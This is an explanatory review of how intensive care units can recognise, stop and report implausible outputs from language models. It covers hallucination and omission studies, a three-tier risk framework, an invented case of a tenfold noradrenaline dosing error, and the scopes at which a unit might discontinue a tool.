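# Escalation and incident reporting for implausible outputs from language models in intensive care

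## Language models in the ICU and the proposed response to a bad output

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Some need ventilators to breathe or drug infusions to maintain their blood pressure, and monitors record their vital signs around the clock. In recent years, ICU clinicians have begun to use large language models (LLMs) to summarize patient records, draft notes and answer clinical questions. An LLM generates text by predicting likely continuations from patterns in its training data.

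An output from a language model is implausible if a competent clinician can see that it is impossible, contradicts the record or the patient, or would be unsafe to follow. Hospitals have much less guidance on handling these outputs than on handling a faulty infusion pump, and most of the published advice consists of expert proposals that nobody has tested in practice. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, by Devanand, Verghese and colleagues in Australia (2026), directly instructs ICU staff to stop using the model for the affected tasks, document what happened, and report it through the department's governance pathway.

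### Who decides in an ICU

Care in the ICU moves faster and produces more data than on an ordinary ward. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) describes staff who must combine many streams of measurements, anticipate sudden deterioration and weigh each organ-supporting treatment against its possible harm, often with too few people on shift. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a prevalence of around 30% during ICU stays for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It also gives hospital death rates of 32% to 55% for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure.

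The units are fairly small. The 22 ICUs in *Designing Nurse–Physician Collaboration to Improve Psychological Safety, Satisfaction and Commitment*, a survey of nurses and doctors, had a median of 12 beds and 38 nurses. A nurse stays at or near the bedside, runs the pumps, records the readings and adjusts some drugs within limits a doctor has prescribed. The junior doctor (a resident or registrar, still in training) examines patients, writes prescriptions and may be the only doctor in the unit at night. The consultant (attending physician in the US) is senior to both, is responsible for the plan and is often on call from home at night.

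These people meet on the ward round, when the team goes from patient to patient and decides the day's treatment. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, 2026) lists an attending physician, trainees, nurses, respiratory therapists and pharmacists, who usually talk in the open area outside the rooms, with frequent interruptions and sometimes a second team in earshot. A written summary of each patient saves time in those conditions, but an error in it reaches everyone at once.

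### Why the errors read so well

An LLM generates text one fragment at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment based on the text so far, selects one, and repeats. It produces a drug dose the same way as any other text. When the patient's record is in the input, the most likely continuation is usually a faithful copy of what the record contains. But generating text does not by itself include checking the finished sentence against the chart, so a wrong figure appears in the same grammar and layout as a right one. The draft also often lacks the gap or question mark that a colleague might leave when unsure of a dose.

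Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Devanand and colleagues add that LLMs cannot independently verify facts or sources, that their training data go out of date, and that they can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which is a difficulty when a patient's history is long and changing.

In Verma's work, researchers used a language model to draft notes from simulated ICU rounds. The model kept leaving things out, so they gave it a fuller template with headings for most organ systems. The model then sometimes filled in headings that the team had not discussed. One draft stated that the patient needed no transfusion at present, which is an ordinary statement in an ICU note, but nobody on the round had mentioned transfusion.

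The reader also contributes to the problem through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less checking than it needs. Devanand and colleagues expect this bias to grow as tasks become more complex and the stakes rise.

### How far use had got by 2026

Published research on LLMs in intensive care is thin. Shi and colleagues searched seven databases up to August 2025, retrieved 2,342 papers and found 41 that met their criteria. These papers studied LLMs for clinical decision support, for documentation and reporting, and for education and communication with patients. Most of the studies were retrospective, which typically means that researchers scored a model's answers on old records or set questions, without affecting any patient's care. Shi and colleagues concluded that LLMs "are not yet ICU experts". Żerdziński and colleagues examined 34 systematic reviews covering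 AI of every kind and found no review-level evidence of decision support in routine, regulated ICU use. In July 2026 Ji, Wu and colleagues, in *Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine*, still described the move from research into routine practice as limited.

LLMs in intensive care have come closest to bedside use in paperwork. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* covers 401 admissions to a neonatal ICU in India and compares discharge summaries drafted by a model with those written by clinicians. However, another LLM scored the summaries, using a rubric that clinicians had defined. Verma's study of AI scribes (tools that turn a recorded conversation into a note) used only simulated ICU rounds, and Verma knew of no earlier study of these tools in an ICU. Veeva's *AI-based informational assistant for automated point of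 care documentation*, a trial registration, describes a study with about 25 ICU physicians at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands. The assistant gives no treatment recommendations, and clinicians must verify everything it produces. Syfrah (2026), a copy of what appears to be the same registration, lists an estimated start date of July 1, 2026.

Researchers have also tried language models on riskier tasks, under study conditions. In *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT and Gemini predict whether patients would leave the ICU and compared the predictions with the ICU physicians' decisions.

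The wards around the ICU have adopted language models faster than ICUs have. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of LLM-drafted discharge summaries inside a Dutch academic hospital's record system. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project for nursing handovers in several Taiwanese hospitals. At the Mayo Clinic, Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, gave a hospital medicine division a general-purpose LLM for two months. At the end, 15 of 17 survey respondents were using it, at a median of 1.5 prompts per workday, and respondents counted hallucinations among its main risks. ICU staff may therefore read model-drafted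 text even if their unit has not bought such a tool, because patients arrive from the wards with their records.

Hospitals have chosen all of the uses described above. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* contrasts systems that organisations select and manage with general chatbots that any clinician can open. According to *Novelty to necessity*, LLMs entered clinical work within months of becoming public in 2022, often without institutional guidance or training. Devanand and colleagues state that ICU clinicians already use them informally, but give no figure.

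Few of the available figures are specific to intensive care. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff who look after general inpatients at one American hospital that had endorsed no AI tool. Of the 54 respondents, 36 used AI in clinical work. Of those 36, 28 used OpenEvidence, a service for medical professionals that draws on medical journals, and only four named ChatGPT. Most used AI in under a quarter of encounters. A survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), a vendor that sells products in this market, found that 40% of respondents had come across unauthorised AI tools in their organisations and nearly 20% had used them. *Survey finds use of unauthorized 'shadow AI' tools running rampant* (Paone, 2026) gives the sample as 518 providers and administrators, and HealthLeaders adds that 10% had used such tools for direct patient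 care.

*Physician use of artificial intelligence doubled since 2023*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports a broader American Medical Association survey in which 81% of nearly 1,700 physicians were using AI at work in early 2026. That figure covers AI in general, so it is a poor guide to the use of unsanctioned chatbots. ICU nurses seem more reserved. Of the 38 in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, 31 rarely used AI of any kind for ICU problems, three usually did and four never did. Informal use does occur in the ICU, but its extent can only be guessed.

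### Words for things that go wrong

Hospitals already have a vocabulary for mishaps, and it carries over to language models without much strain.

An **adverse event** is harm to a patient that comes from care rather than from the illness, whether or not anyone was careless. For example, a doctor threading a catheter into a large vein near the collarbone punctures the lung, and the lung collapses.

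A **near miss** is an error that could have harmed a patient, but someone caught it or it had no effect. For example, a nurse enters 20 units of insulin an hour instead of 2, and a colleague notices the error before the pump starts.

A **hazard** is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not an error has affected anyone's care. For example, two strengths of the same drug might be kept in one drawer with nearly identical labels.

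An **incident report** is a structured account of an adverse event, near miss or hazard. Staff file it so that the hospital can learn from it, and they keep it separate from the patient's record. For example, a nurse who finds two look-alike syringes in a drawer records the place, the time and a description of the labels on the hospital's form, but need not mention them in any patient's notes.

### An invented case

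The following case is invented, and its details are fixed here so that each step of the response has something definite to work on.

A hospital runs an LLM inside its record system. Overnight, the LLM drafts a summary of every ICU patient for the morning ward round. One patient, who weighs 80 kg, has sepsis, and his blood pressure has fallen so far that he needs noradrenaline, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Staff set the dose by body weight, in micrograms per kilogram per minute (mcg/kg/min). The charted dose is 0.15, and the pump is running at that rate, but the model's draft lists 1.5. The junior doctor on duty reads the draft at 3 a.m. and notices the discrepancy. The consultant is on call at home. Nobody has changed the pump's rate, and the patient's blood pressure is steady.

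The true rate for this patient is 12 micrograms a minute, but the draft lists 120. Someone might set the pump to match the draft, which would be very dangerous. Less obviously, the morning team might believe the number, think the patient is far sicker than he is, and plan extra drugs or a grim conversation with his family.

The doctor caught the error before it affected care, so this is a near miss. There is also a hazard, because whatever misplaced the decimal point may have done the same in another patient's draft that night.

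### Three tiers of use

Devanand and colleagues sort LLM tasks by how much harm a wrong output could do, whether staff could reverse a decision based on it, and how much independent clinical judgement they need to interpret the output safely.

| Tier | Examples | What the authors require |
|---|---|---|
| 1: low risk | Drafts of discharge summaries, handover notes and records of family meetings; teaching and exam material; audit planning | A clinician reviews the text before use and remains accountable for it |
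| 2: moderate risk | Summaries for ward rounds; help with guidelines and protocols; comparisons of drug classes; checklists | A clinician verifies the output against the record or an authoritative source; a senior clinician reviews anything that informs management |
| 3: high risk | Autonomous diagnosis or treatment advice; drug dosing; ventilator settings; adjustment of drugs that support the circulation; prognosis; triage; end-of-life decisions | No routine use; only governed research or institutional pilots with formal oversight |

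Devanand and colleagues hold that the same output may be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another, and the model's sophistication does not affect the tier. Education is their clearest example. Exam revision belongs in Tier 1, but teaching that feeds into current practice belongs in Tier 2, because a trainee who learns a wrong resuscitation sequence from an LLM and applies it in an emergency can injure someone. Oversight rises with the tier, from the individual clinician to the department and then to the institution.

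The boundary between Tier 1 and Tier 2 is less clear than the table suggests. Handover notes are in Tier 1 and ward-round summaries in Tier 2, yet the two can contain much the same facts, and the doctor who takes over a shift acts on the handover. Devanand and colleagues offer a helpful rule that any output that informs a decision about a patient's management counts as at least Tier 2, however the interaction began. Applied strictly, though, this rule would move much of Tier 1 up, including discharge summaries, because the next doctor uses them to see which drugs to continue.

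They propose the same rule for what they call tier creep, in which a clinician starts on a Tier 1 task and gradually lets the output into clinical reasoning without noticing. Creep can also start at Tier 2. If the junior doctor in the invented case had believed the draft, typed a follow-up question about adding a second drug, and prescribed what came back, the work would have gone from summarising (Tier 2) to treatment (Tier 3) in one window, with nothing on the screen to mark the change. Some clinicians use AI for Tier 2 work from the first prompt: 31 of the 36 AI users whom Bagla and colleagues surveyed consulted it about testing or treatment options.

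Devanand and colleagues supply a decision table to make the tiers usable on a shift. Its first three questions, one for each criterion, are whether an error could directly harm the patient, whether the decision is reversible if wrong, and whether acting on the output requires autonomous clinical judgement. A yes to the third means Tier 3, and the clinician stops. The answers to the first two can point to different tiers. For example, a nurse can turn a noradrenaline pump back down in seconds, so the decision is reversible, which points to Tier 1, but the potential for direct harm points to Tier 2 or 3. The table has no tie-break, so the clinician has to fall back on the rule about management decisions.

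Tier 2 work involves four checks. First, the clinician verifies the output against the record or an authoritative source. Second, a senior clinician reviews any output that informs management. Until that review, the clinician should escalate before acting, which means passing the doubtful output, or the decision it affects, to someone with more authority. Third, the clinician asks whether the task is still the one they began. Fourth, the clinician either documents and reports any unexpected or implausible output, or stops using the model and reports the output.

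The accompanying text is stricter than the table, which, read literally, seems to let clinicians keep using the model once they have reported a bad output. According to the text, when an output is unexpected, impossible or potentially harmful, clinicians should stop using the model for those tasks, document the incident and report it through the designated departmental pathway. In the invented case, the junior doctor has already checked the draft and found an error. The remaining steps are harder to apply at 3 a.m. "Those tasks" could mean this patient's summary or every summary in the unit, and the instruction does not specify whether a wrong number that nobody has acted on justifies waking the consultant.

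### How the six authors built the framework

The framework began as a narrative review, which selects and interprets literature without the strict selection and grading rules of a systematic review. Devanand and colleagues searched PubMed, Embase and Google Scholar for work from January 2020 to January 2025 and grouped the results by theme. The six authors, who had expertise in intensive care, digital health and informatics, then considered alternative tier structures and revised the tiers in successive rounds of discussion until they agreed. Because they had no prospective ICU trials of LLMs to draw on, they assigned each task to a tier using their expert judgment.

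They are candid about this. They call the framework "hypothesis-generating" and say that it is not a guideline ready for practice.

The search also closed about 17 months before publication, and vendors have since replaced many of the models in that literature. This matters little for most of the scheme, because a tenfold dosing error does the same harm whichever model made it. It matters more for Tier 3, which the paper justifies partly on the grounds that the tasks exceed the demonstrated abilities of general-purpose LLMs. Better models could weaken that argument, but trials in working ICUs would be needed to show this.

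The instruction on bad outputs has less support than the tiers. It is a single uncited sentence, and the paper includes no test of whether staff would follow it or whether doing so would make patients safer.

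## What counts as an implausible output

Devanand and colleagues don't define any of the words that trigger the instruction to stop, document and report, such as "unexpected" and "implausible", so readers must judge for themselves what counts. "Unexpected" is the most problematic, because a rare diagnosis that turns out to be right is also unexpected, and more outputs will surprise a new trainee than a consultant.

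### Five grounds

Staff need two grounds for calling an output implausible besides impossibility, contradiction and danger. The output may contain a statement that the chart neither supports nor contradicts, or advice that the hospital never approved the tool to give. The table lists all five grounds as questions for the junior doctor in the invented case. An output that fails any one of them counts as implausible. The list is a working proposal that nobody has tested on a ward.

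| Ground | Question for the clinician | Example in the patient with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Could this be true of anyone, or of this patient in these circumstances? | 3 litres of fluid in, 2 litres out, and a balance of plus 4 |
| Contradicts the record or the patient | Do the chart, the pump, the monitor or the patient show otherwise? | Noradrenaline at 1.5 mcg/kg/min when the pump is running at 0.15 |
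| Unsupported | Where did this come from? | An account of a family meeting that appears in no note |
| Outside the permitted task | Did the hospital approve the tool for this? | An overnight summary that ends with advice to add a second drug |
| Unsafe | Would following this harm the patient? | Advice to switch the noradrenaline off during a scan |

An output can be impossible because of the circumstances as well as the arithmetic. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe their audit of three commercial AI scribes. Two of the scribes included a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. Each finding might look ordinary, but nobody can examine an abdomen by telephone. In an ICU, the equivalent would be a note that a deeply sedated patient "denies chest pain".

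Contradictions between a draft and the chart need more care, because the chart can be wrong too. Fox and colleagues also compared 98 reference notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the same consultations. They found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A mismatch between draft and chart therefore shows only that at least one of them is wrong, and the doctor may have to go to the bedside to find out which. In the invented case, the doctor can find out by checking the pump.

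Some unsupported statements are easy to classify, such as the average body temperature that Chen and colleagues' nursing handover tool sometimes produced in testing, which nobody had documented. Inferences are harder to classify. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined 31 summaries of calls about patients with heart attacks. One summary named hepatic encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver disease) as a diagnosis because the call had mentioned both an altered mental state and cirrhosis. Neither doctor had made that diagnosis. The raters labelled such inferences hallucinations but did not report them as inaccurate.

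*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts information as a hallucination if the reference text neither contains nor entails it. A summary may describe a blood pressure of 70/40 as low, because the reading entails that. Inferring encephalopathy from confusion and cirrhosis is reasonable but unsupported, since the same patient might have bled into the brain. A doctor should check the inference before it is repeated in the next note as an established diagnosis.

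An output outside the permitted task can be correct. A tool may suggest a second drug that the patient needs, but a hospital that approved the tool only for summaries has no grounds for trusting its treatment advice.

### Hard cases

The tenfold dose error is easy to classify once someone has found it, because it contradicts the chart and would be unsafe to follow. Finding it is harder, because some patients in extreme shock do receive 1.5 mcg/kg/min. Any ICU nurse would have questioned a dose of 150, but to catch the error at 1.5, the reader has to compare the draft with the chart or the pump.

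Suppose instead that the draft lists a penicillin allergy that nobody on the unit has heard of. If the chart says "no known allergies", the draft contradicts it. If the allergy field is blank, the claim is unsupported. Either way, the doctor shouldn't just delete it, because the model may have drawn on an old letter that the doctor has not read. It is safer to ask the family or the pharmacist and to treat the allergy as possible until they answer. An invented allergy can keep a patient with sepsis from getting the best antibiotic. A model can also erase a real allergy. In simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found that a scribe had recorded an allergy to prawns as "nil known", one of 46 errors in 2,160 data points.

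A correct but rare diagnosis should not count as implausible. For example, a doctor might ask an approved reference tool which conditions resemble sepsis and get an answer that includes haemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare disorder in which an overactive immune system damages the body's own organs. The doctor had not thought of it, but it is a real disease that resembles sepsis, and the patient's blood results fit. Surprise is not one of the five grounds for calling an output implausible, so the doctor discusses the diagnosis with a senior colleague, as with any other idea.

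If the same diagnosis had appeared unprompted in the overnight summary, the output would fail because it was unsupported and outside the task, even if the patient had the disease. The doctor would then need to deal separately with the tool and the patient. The unit needs to address the tool going beyond its approved use, and the patient needs a test for a possibly dangerous illness, regardless of where the suggestion came from.

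Defensible differences of opinion also do not count as implausible outputs. Intensivists disagree about when to add a second blood-pressure drug, and an accurate summary of a guideline is not a malfunction just because the consultant dislikes the guideline.

Some variation between answers to the same question is normal, given how an LLM generates text. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a measure of how consistently a model responds to identical input. The variation may be large. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a summary tool built into the records of a seven-hospital system. *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (Yesil Science, 2026), a second-hand account of their preprint, reports that only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries matched in meaning. If every difference counted as implausible, staff would have to stop and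 report most of the time.

When two answers differ, it is better to test each one separately. If one gives the potassium as 3.1 and the other as 5.9 for the same blood sample, at least one contradicts the laboratory result. If they recommend different antibiotics and reputable guidelines support both, the difference may be a matter of opinion. Neither answer is fit to use if the doctor can't check the point on which they differ.

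Harmless wording errors only need correcting. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) defined a clinically relevant error for its survey respondents as one that, left uncorrected in the record, "could have affected the diagnosis, treatment, follow-up, or safety of a patient". Errors of style, formatting or language did not count. The size of an error is a poor guide to its clinical relevance. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cardiology note that described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as severe. The model's summary had "moderate" instead, a one-word error that could have altered the treatment.

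The hardest case is a summary that omits a positive blood culture (bacteria grown from the patient's blood) recorded in the chart. Every sentence in the summary is true, so none fails any of the five questions, yet the team may continue an antibiotic that doesn't work. A summary stating that no organism had grown would be easier to classify, because it would contradict the record. The definition applies only to statements a reader can object to, so it can't cover a pure omission. Staff should therefore treat an omission as a separate kind of failure, but respond as they would to an implausible output, provided the missing fact was in the source and mattered for safe care.

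### How often summaries go wrong

Published rates of hallucination range from about 1% to over 40%, largely because researchers count different things. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, gives no pooled figure because definitions, models, settings and outcome measures varied so much. Only five of the 21 sources were empirical studies or model evaluations.

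Three more sets of figures should be considered alongside those from Kahl and from Bodanki. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had reviewers look for errors in GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate model-written notes sentence by sentence, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports their results. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, looked only for omissions. They trained a detector on clinicians' past summaries to predict which sentences in a chart a clinician would carry over, then flagged any that were missing from the model's draft.

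| Study | Design and sample | Model | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Review of 100 emergency summaries | GPT-4 | In 42% of summaries | In 47% of summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | Free-text comments by 10 physicians on 147 summaries, August–September 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5 comments | 46 comments |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 annotated sentences | 18 experimental configurations | 1.47% | 3.45% |
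| Lin and colleagues | Two clinicians' review of flagged omissions in 25 internal medicine admissions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not studied | Mean of 5.6 per summary |
| Bodanki and colleagues, from Yesil Science | Automated check of 671 summaries | Epic's built-in tool | 11.79% of separate statements | – |

The 42% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because 15 of the hallucinations that Williams and colleagues list arose when GPT-4 filled in redacted text, for instance by supplying "headache" where the original had a gap. A live hospital record has no such gaps. The five hallucinations in Kahl's study are probably an undercount, because the physicians commented freely and did not have to check every line. Some of the 46 omissions may have occurred because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (the fragments in which a model processes text) at a time. Kahl and colleagues note that GPT-5.1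 can take in 400,000.

Bodanki's 11.79% is the share of individual statements that an automated detector flagged, not the share of summaries with an error. With about 60 statements per summary, that is roughly seven flagged statements in each. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of statements, but that test covered only five summaries. If every disagreement was a false alarm, and the same pattern held across all the summaries, the true rate would be closer to 9%.

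The number of omissions a study finds depends heavily on its method. Lin's study counted an omission if either of the two clinicians confirmed it, which raises the count, but the clinicians reviewed no more than ten candidates per summary from each detector, which lowers it. A rival method, in which an LLM scored the importance of every sentence, found 3.3 confirmed omissions per summary on the same admissions.

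A pilot at Stanford suggests the same. According to TechTarget, 11 hospital physicians there received nightly drafts for ten weeks from a system that also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford University (2026) describes the errors as rare. Differences between the two systems may explain part of the gap, but busy physicians who report what they happen to notice will also find fewer errors than reviewers who have a list of suspected omissions to check.

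Omissions were more common than hallucinations in every study in the table that counted both. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) also found that omissions were the most common error when they tested seven commercial scribes on eight standardised consultations. The scribe that missed the prawn allergy was an exception, making 36 wrong entries and leaving out 10, but it used video as well as sound.

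Doctors also leave things out. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians assessed narratives of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. According to a summary by Stoiacovici and colleagues, the two kinds were equal in overall quality, but the model's narratives had more errors, mainly omissions, and higher ratings for potential harm.

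Figures from intensive care are scarce. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI, 2026) reports validating a handover tool for a cardiothoracic ICU across 8,924 outputs, a far larger sample than most. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, which used records from an intensive care database, 15 surgeons gave 150 ratings. For correctness, 35 of the 150 (23%) were a 1 or a 2, the lowest scores. But 26 of those 35 came from cases that at first appeared to give the wrong postoperative day. Without them, only 6% of the ratings were low, so the result depends largely on whether those dates were wrong. Ratings like these are also a poor substitute for an error rate in overnight summaries on a general ICU.

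### Errors that look right

A critic of the whole procedure could argue as follows:

1. The procedure starts only when someone notices a bad output.
2. The most dangerous errors look plausible, so people tend not to notice them.
3. A rule that depends on implausibility will therefore miss the errors that matter most.

The first premise is true of the rule as Devanand and colleagues wrote it, since no alarm sounds when a model gets something wrong. Hospitals could try to build such an alarm. Lin's detector takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 US cents per summary. But automated checking is weakest on omissions. Fox and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how often the judges scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered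 fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing one. Detection improved when the method first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive version still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones.

The best example for the second premise comes from ECRI (2026), an independent US non-profit that tests medical devices. In electrosurgery, a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current, which is carried away by a pad on the patient's skin called the return electrode. ECRI asked a chatbot whether it was acceptable to place this pad over the shoulder blade, and it said yes. Following that advice would put the patient at risk of burns, because a pad over bone can make poor contact and concentrate the current in a small area. The answer looks normal, and no patient's chart contradicts it.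 It fails the safety question in the table, but only a reader who already knows where the pad should go can tell.

Errors in summaries can read just as smoothly. In the study of heart attack calls, summaries sometimes recorded a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready to give. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". In fact the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures diabetes control. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet attending physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI-written drafts.

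So some dangerous errors do look plausible, but none of these studies tests whether the most dangerous ones do. A tenfold overdose of noradrenaline would do more damage than most subtle errors if it reached the patient, though someone is also more likely to catch it. The critic doesn't need to show that the most dangerous errors look plausible, because a procedure that misses some dangerous errors is already a problem.

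The conclusion applies to any unit that waits for an output to look wrong. The obvious response is to check every output against the record, however sensible it looks, which Devanand and colleagues already require for Tier 2 work. A junior doctor who compares each infusion rate with the chart will find the 1.5 even if it seems unremarkable. The instruction to stop and report then applies to whatever the check finds.

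This reply is sound, but it requires a lot from staff. The patient's record doesn't help with the electrode, so the clinician needs a manual or a knowledgeable colleague. The clinician can notice an omission only by reading the chart as well as the draft. Kahl and colleagues regard missing information as harder to detect than hallucinations, but Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other objective errors.

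People also skip the check. Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. On average, these 56 estimated that they checked 70% of outputs line by line, although 36 had come across a clinically relevant error. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less.

Checking the summaries also takes time. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent over five minutes reviewing each chart. At that pace, a full check of a 12-bed unit would take the junior doctor an hour a night, and ICU charts are often much longer than outpatient ones. The doctor would be doing the reading that the summary was meant to save. Even at Stanford, where physicians could decide how to use the drafts, the time saved was modest.

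A unit could compromise by always checking the lines where an error would do most harm, such as infusion rates, allergies, culture results and ventilator settings. The audit that Fox and colleagues describe gives some support for this. Of 565 notes by the three scribes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Staff would read the rest of the draft less closely and miss more errors there, though a random audit could estimate how many.

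Chen and colleagues went further and stopped using the model to write vital signs in their handover tool. They judged the risk unacceptable even with a nurse reviewing every note, so they had the system display the recorded values directly. A hospital could do the same with infusion rates, which would have kept the 1.5 out of the draft.

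## Stopping use of the model

Discontinuation means stopping use of a model within a stated scope until a stated condition is met. Devanand and colleagues give the scope as "those tasks", but their main text doesn't state a condition for resuming use. A junior doctor following the instruction at night therefore has to decide which uses to stop and for how long.

### Two readings of the rule

According to the framework's text, clinicians should stop using the model after a bad output, but the decision table's only question about that output is whether they have documented and reported it. If they have not, the listed action is "Discontinue and report", and under a note below the table, they must do this before proceeding. On this reading, they could resume using the model once they have documented and reported the output.

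Read literally, the table would also require turning off a model that is working normally, because a clinician who has seen nothing odd has reported nothing, so the answer is no. This is surely not the intended meaning. The question is also listed among the checks for Tier 2 (work that informs clinical reasoning), while the sentence in the text covers every tier. Suppose a discharge summary, which is Tier 1 work, describes a family meeting that never happened. The text requires the doctor to stop using the model for discharge summaries, while the table only requires the doctor to revise the draft.

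Stopping use of the model makes more sense than only reporting the output, because a report does not change the software. It does go further than Australia's national advice. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) tells clinicians to correct errors in summaries and to escalate any risk, near miss or harm immediately, but it doesn't tell them to stop using the tool. AGPAL, which accredits Australian medical practices, includes being ready to "adjust or stop use if problems arise" in its summary of the Commission's AI guides. Under that wording, clinicians still have to judge when a problem is bad enough to act on.

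### Five scopes

The scopes below are a proposal, and nobody has tested them in an ICU.

| Scope | What stops | Who could order it | How fast | What replaces the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | Use of this draft or answer | Whoever is reading it | At once | The chart, the pump and the patient |
| One task | One kind of work, such as overnight summaries, for every patient on the unit | The doctor or nurse in charge of the shift, until the consultant reviews the decision | Within minutes | Summaries written from the chart |
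| One patient | Every use of the model on one patient's record | The doctor or nurse looking after the patient | Within minutes | Direct reading of that chart |
| The unit | Every use of the tool in the ICU | The consultant on duty or the tool's clinical owner | Within an hour | A written downtime procedure |
| The hospital | Every use of the tool everywhere | The hospital's oversight committee, or a health authority above it | The same day if patients are at risk, otherwise after a review | Downtime procedures in each department, then another tool or none |

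Whether to stop using the model for one task or for one patient depends on the likely cause of the error. If the software handles infusion rates badly, every patient's summary is suspect and staff should stop using the model for summaries. If somebody typed a wrong figure into one patient's notes, the other summaries may be fine, but anything the model writes about that patient could repeat the figure.

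Some research designs limit a stop to one module or one patient. Mohammad Azmi, Abdul Jalal and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, plan to test a ChatGPT-based chatbot that prepares patients for colonoscopy. A single piece of advice that could cause direct physical harm suspends the affected module, and clinicians counsel patients in person if the chatbot's advice is inadequate. *DxDirector* describes an experimental diagnostic system that stops planning for a patient when its safety score turns red. The system then hands the case to a physician and waits for an explicit acknowledgement before the model does anything more. A summary tool without such a score depends on a person to notice the problem and stop using it.

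For wider stops, *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026), which covers AI that interprets heart tests, proposes a named clinical owner for each tool and an institutional body with authority to restrict, pause or withdraw it. Ngwu calls the authority to stop use "nonnegotiable". The arrangement would suit an ICU in office hours, but the owner is probably asleep overnight, so somebody on the shift needs the power to stop a task without asking first. An unnecessary stop usually adds an hour or two of reading, which is a good reason to let junior staff order one.

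An order to withdraw a tool can also come from outside the hospital. Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* (2025) reports that Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, warned NHS organisations by letter in June 2025 to stop using unregistered AI scribes. Tech Monitor reports that several non-compliant products were still in widespread use at the time. The letter concerned national standards for data protection and clinical safety, so it is a precedent for the power to withdraw a tool but doesn't show how quickly a hospital could react to a dangerous output.

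Stopping the model, at any scope, works only if staff know what to do instead. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, want hospitals to define downtime procedures in advance. For overnight summaries, that could be a blank template and a rule about who reads which charts before the round. Some functions are harder to replace. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, which covers software that decides when to send people health prompts, warns that the right fallback is not always obvious.

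The stop also has to apply to drafts the model has already written. If the doctor stops the task but leaves the night's summaries in the record system, the morning team will open them.

### Whether to stop at the first error

The argument for stopping at once is that nobody knows the cause of an implausible output when it appears, that the same cause may produce another error that looks normal, and that staff can safely do the work by hand until someone has found the cause.

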